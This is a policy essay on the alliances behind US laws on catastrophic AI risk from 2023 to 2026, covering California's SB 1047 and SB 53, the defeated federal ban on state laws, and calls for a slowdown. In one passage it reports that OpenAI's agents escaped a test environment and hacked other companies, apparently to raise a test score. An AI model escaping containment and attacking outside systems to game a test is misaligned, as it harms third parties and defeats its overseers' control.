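These examples cannot show how protection usually comes about. Historians can explain almost any reform by either ideals or interests, and researchers who study only successful reforms miss the campaigns that had powerful allies and still failed. A fair test would also include groups that gained no protection.

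The history suggests that advocates should look for living people who want some of the same things. Companies that build railways and power stations need stable policies for decades, and many of today's children will still be alive in 2090. A government that planned well for the next 30 years would adopt many of the policies that longtermists want, without having to represent people who are not yet born.

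## Coalitions for laws on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Until about 2023, most of the people who warned that AI could destroy humanity were philosophers, a minority of computer scientists and longtermist donors. By late 2026, three US states had passed laws addressing that risk, and the heads of several AI companies were asking for federal rules. Few of the new supporters were longtermists. Parents, unions, Republican governors, Christian conservatives and AI companies had their own reasons, and their points of agreement varied from one alliance to the next.

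### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023, a San Francisco nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Philosophers and experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

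The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. But that motive can't explain why so many academics signed, and the worry wasn't limited to people selling AI. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, and an average of 16%, for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad.

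The statement was easy to sign because it proposed no specific action, and making the prevention of extinction a priority could mean anything from a few research grants to a worldwide ban. Two months earlier, Elon Musk and many researchers had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the heads of the three leading companies had not.

### California's first bill

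In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio supported it because they feared such catastrophes. Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was already fighting the use of AI copies of performers, also supported it. After Wiener softened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress opposed it.

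The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly that is 54 votes, six more than the bill received.

Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill.

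### What the second bill dropped

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the texts of the two bills, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
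| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, in one incident |
| Before training | Be able to shut the model down, and adopt a safety protocol | No equivalent duty |
| Standard of safety | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Illegal if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | Legal if the developer publishes a report |
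| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
| Oversight | New nine-member board to approve regulations and guidance | State technology department advises the legislature on definitions |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Check who their biggest customers are, and be able to cut them off | No duty |
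| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Local rules | Left alone | Cities and counties may not add their own |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Planned | Planned |

The maximum penalties are much lower under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, a first violation that caused harm could have cost the developer up to $50 million under SB 1047. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can be fined.

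Some of these changes came very late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what Wiener gave up to meet objections. Earlier versions of the bill required audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million, allowed penalties of up to $10 million and let the state's attorney general update which developers the law covered.

The concessions don't seem to have won many votes. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), almost the same as for SB 1047, and an earlier, stronger version of SB 53 had passed the Senate by 37 to 0. Wiener needed to win over the governor, who had shown that he would use his veto.

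Newsom's stated reasons for the veto explain only part of what changed. SB 53 still covers only the largest models, and it exempts small companies from most duties, although his expert group had warned against rules based on the size of the developer. Business groups made the same objection, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. The experts had also favoured independent safety checks, which the final bill left out. Newsom may have cared more about the burden on California's most valuable industry than he indicated in his veto message.

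More than 50 organisations supported SB 53, including the Existential Risk Observatory, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the state's union federation and a group called AI for Animals. The law doesn't mention children, jobs or animals. Some supporters may have seen it as a first step towards controlling AI companies, which would make this an incompletely theorized agreement. The University of California and several unions, also listed as supporters, stood to gain something more definite. The planned computing cluster would go to the university if possible, and unions would appoint or supply three of the 14 members of the group designing it. These are small side payments, and they depend on the legislature providing the money.

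In its letter of support, Anthropic gave a commercial reason as well as a safety one. It said that it and its main rivals already published safety frameworks, but that competition could tempt them to stop. The law would require all of them to keep publishing, so being careful wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable case for the law, but it also means the law required little that the leading companies weren't already doing.

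Even so, SB 53 did more than approve current practice. Companies now break the law if they break their own safety frameworks, and they must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. By September 2026, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws.

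### Stopping a ban on state laws

While Wiener was negotiating, Republicans in Congress nearly made the negotiation pointless by trying to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was in the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the law that later cut clean energy credits. Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers wanted the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The Senate version made part of states' broadband funding depend on complying with the ban.

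The ban's opponents had little in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects many of their statements. Woolf interviewed several of the conservatives among them for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

- Seventeen Republican governors objected that Congress was taking away the states' powers.
- Forty state attorneys general pointed out that the ban would affect hundreds of existing and proposed laws.
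- Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass protections for children, and her legislature would not meet again for two years.
- Civil rights groups were thinking of AI systems that deny people health care, and of scams and fake intimate images.
- Trial lawyers warned that the wording would block lawsuits by people whom AI had injured or defrauded.
- Some Christian conservatives thought it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind.

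Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, offered a compromise that would limit it to five years and exempt some state laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who worried about children's safety online, accepted the compromise but withdrew her support after Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and other populists complained to her office. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

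That vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Mark Beall, a lobbyist for AI safeguards, told Woolf that senators had realised during the night that the ban didn't have enough support, which left many of its backers with nothing to gain by voting for it. The real contest was among a few Republicans. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the ban, blamed its defeat on hostility within the party to big technology companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*.

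Public opinion probably helped. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned against the ban, cites a poll in which Americans opposed it by three to one, and Trump voters by more than 20 points. Opposing the ban was also an unusually easy cause to unite behind, because the partners only had to agree to stop it and could then each pursue a different state law. Normally, each additional partner with a veto narrows the options, as in the bargain over the reserve fund.

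Supporters of the ban tried again in November 2025, this time through a defence bill. UnHerd (2025) describes an opposing alliance that ranged from progressive Democrats to Bannon and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Congress left the ban out of the bill. The coalition could win votes there, but it did not have the same influence over Trump, who signed an executive order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

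### A prohibition with conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, sought signatures from the same kind of alliance for a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. By November, more than 50,000 people had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety.

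Signatories included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Pope's adviser on AI. The statement, as quoted by Gizmodo, gave them many reasons to sign, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and extinction.

The demand was much stronger than anything in SB 1047, but it did not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, how to measure public buy-in, or what would happen if China did not join. Signatories could also interpret it in different ways. The Daily Beast quotes one who said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

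Bannon joined the alliance, but it lost the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have carried out its demand voluntarily. They had signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of them, but did not sign the later one, which would have stopped work they were already doing.

### Asking for a way to slow down

The companies came back in the summer of 2026, after several alarming events. In June, Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, apparently to get a better test score.

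A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared that AI systems would soon design their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

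The Decoder notes that the signatories disagreed with each other. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that people had to slow the race in order to survive. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped write the letter, which may be one reason the letter is cautious.

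Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies that want to slow down would ask for help. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing is the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both race and each gains only 1. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice, but neither company can impose it on the other.

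The penalty also has to apply to everyone. In the game studied by Hauser and colleagues, binding three of the five players did little good, and American officials worry that China would not be bound. There is also domestic resistance. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, so a slowdown could reduce the savings of millions of people who have no other stake in AI.

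In September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, with outsiders to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

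The request was striking because the people making it had just passed laws on the subject, but OpenAI's incident suggests why they made it. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Separately, they must report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An escape that harms only other companies' computers might not meet either condition. SB 1047 also covered autonomous behaviour that merely increased the risk of a catastrophe, so it would have been more likely to require a report.

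### Rules proposed by the companies

Voluntary agreements between competitors create an antitrust problem. On 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public calls for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said there was no need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help.

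A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid much of the difficulty of getting them to agree. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and model testers would not need a licence.

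The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which was what the 2025 alliance had formed to prevent. Anthropic said this part was badly worded and that it would rewrite it. A single national rule would spare companies from following many different ones, but states could not go further if Congress passed a weak law.

Amodei asked for more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to stop dangerous training runs. It also proposed that a company that had built a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

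Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable because a company with hundreds of safety researchers can meet such requirements more easily than a new competitor. A compulsory wait could also help the leading company if its rivals have to wait too.

But whether the charge holds depends on the details of each policy. SB 53 puts nearly all its duties on the richest companies, so it gives small competitors an advantage. A waiting period that applied only after a company built a much stronger model would mostly delay the leaders. The parts of Anthropic's proposals that would save it trouble, such as overriding state laws, deserve the most suspicion. A company's motive is also a poor guide to a policy's effects. Outside testing could make a model safer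 even if the company that proposed it hoped to embarrass a rival.

### The president's changing position

Trump told reporters on 14 September 2026 that fears of AI destroying humanity were a "hoax" (Associated Press). Three weeks later he announced a task force on the subject, led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage, but his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg).

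His government had already acted more forcefully in the summer. According to Nolan, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of another. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to hold back a model.

Such power is also easy to lose. The government restricted these models with few published rules, so companies could not plan for the restrictions, and the president could end them at any time without asking Congress. Populists who distrust technology companies may have pushed Trump towards caution, and investors may have pushed him away from it. A coalition that relies on one person's changeable views has much weaker support than one that has passed a law.

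### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Americans want some regulation of AI, but the kind they seem to want depends on how they are asked. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of respondents in a 2023 survey supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters a choice of approaches, and a majority preferred measures to make AI safe over an outright ban or leaving companies alone. Opinion may have changed in three years, but the question's format probably matters too. People asked only about a ban can support it to express worry, and may prefer something milder when it is offered.

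The organisations that run these polls often want regulation themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation, and only 5% supported development without any. The institute published this in the same month as its statement on superintelligence. Pollsters with less at stake have also found that people worry about AI, though they asked less about particular laws. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and had little trust in it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI.

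The Wisconsin survey also found that AI is not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to serve the public. This helps explain why Bannon and Bernie Sanders could oppose the same ban. However, climate policy in Britain had support from both parties until its costs became a campaign issue.

Voters have also ranked AI low among their concerns. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 hardly anyone mentioned AI. The hacking incidents of 2026 may have raised its rank. But a legislator who votes against a popular AI bill still risks little if voters decide based on prices and immigration, and can expect gratitude from companies that care more about AI laws than any other issue.

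### Extinction and present harms

Campaigners who worry about biased algorithms, scams and lost jobs have often suspected that talk of extinction helps companies draw attention away from these problems. The journal Nature made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, a month after the extinction statement.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about catastrophic risks from AI make people less worried about its present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. People in every group were already more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

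This is good evidence that one worry doesn't reduce the other, at least for a few minutes after reading a headline. Critics can still reply that the two compete in politics, because a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a governor who has signed one AI law may feel free to reject the next. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, budgets or news coverage.

American state politics only partly supports the critics. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, and Wiener spent two years on it and its predecessor. But during those years states also passed many laws on fake images, children's safety and automated decisions, and the attorneys general who fought the federal ban were mostly defending laws of that kind. People worried about extinction gained a great deal from that fight, because California could not have enforced SB 53 if states had lost the power to regulate AI.

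### Donors and campaign money

The first advocates of laws to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI had money and expertise before they had the support of many voters. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Most of the money went through a fellowship run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from present harms and towards rules that might suit the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the same donors. Horizon said it supplied expertise and did not promote particular policies.

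Congress does lack technical staff, partly because it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, and many industries and foundations pay for fellows to work there. But the complaint resembles Cremer and Kemp's objection that a small group has defined which risks count. An adviser can influence a bill without persuading any voters, so the bill may have few defenders when someone attacks it. Opponents can also attack the donors and ignore the argument for the bill.

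Opponents of these laws have more money than supporters. Woolf reports that in August 2025, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two political funds that would oppose AI-sceptic candidates in the 2026 elections. One of these funds chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress, as its first target. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation.

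Such spending can work without changing many voters' minds. If a legislator expects an AI bill to bring in a few million dollars of hostile advertising and almost no extra votes, the safest choice is to let someone else sponsor it. The industry lost in 2025 when governors, parents' groups and churches gave Republican senators a reason to fear their own supporters more than the industry's money. Those groups would be harder to mobilise for a bill on waiting periods between training runs, because the harm it is meant to prevent has not yet happened to anyone they know.
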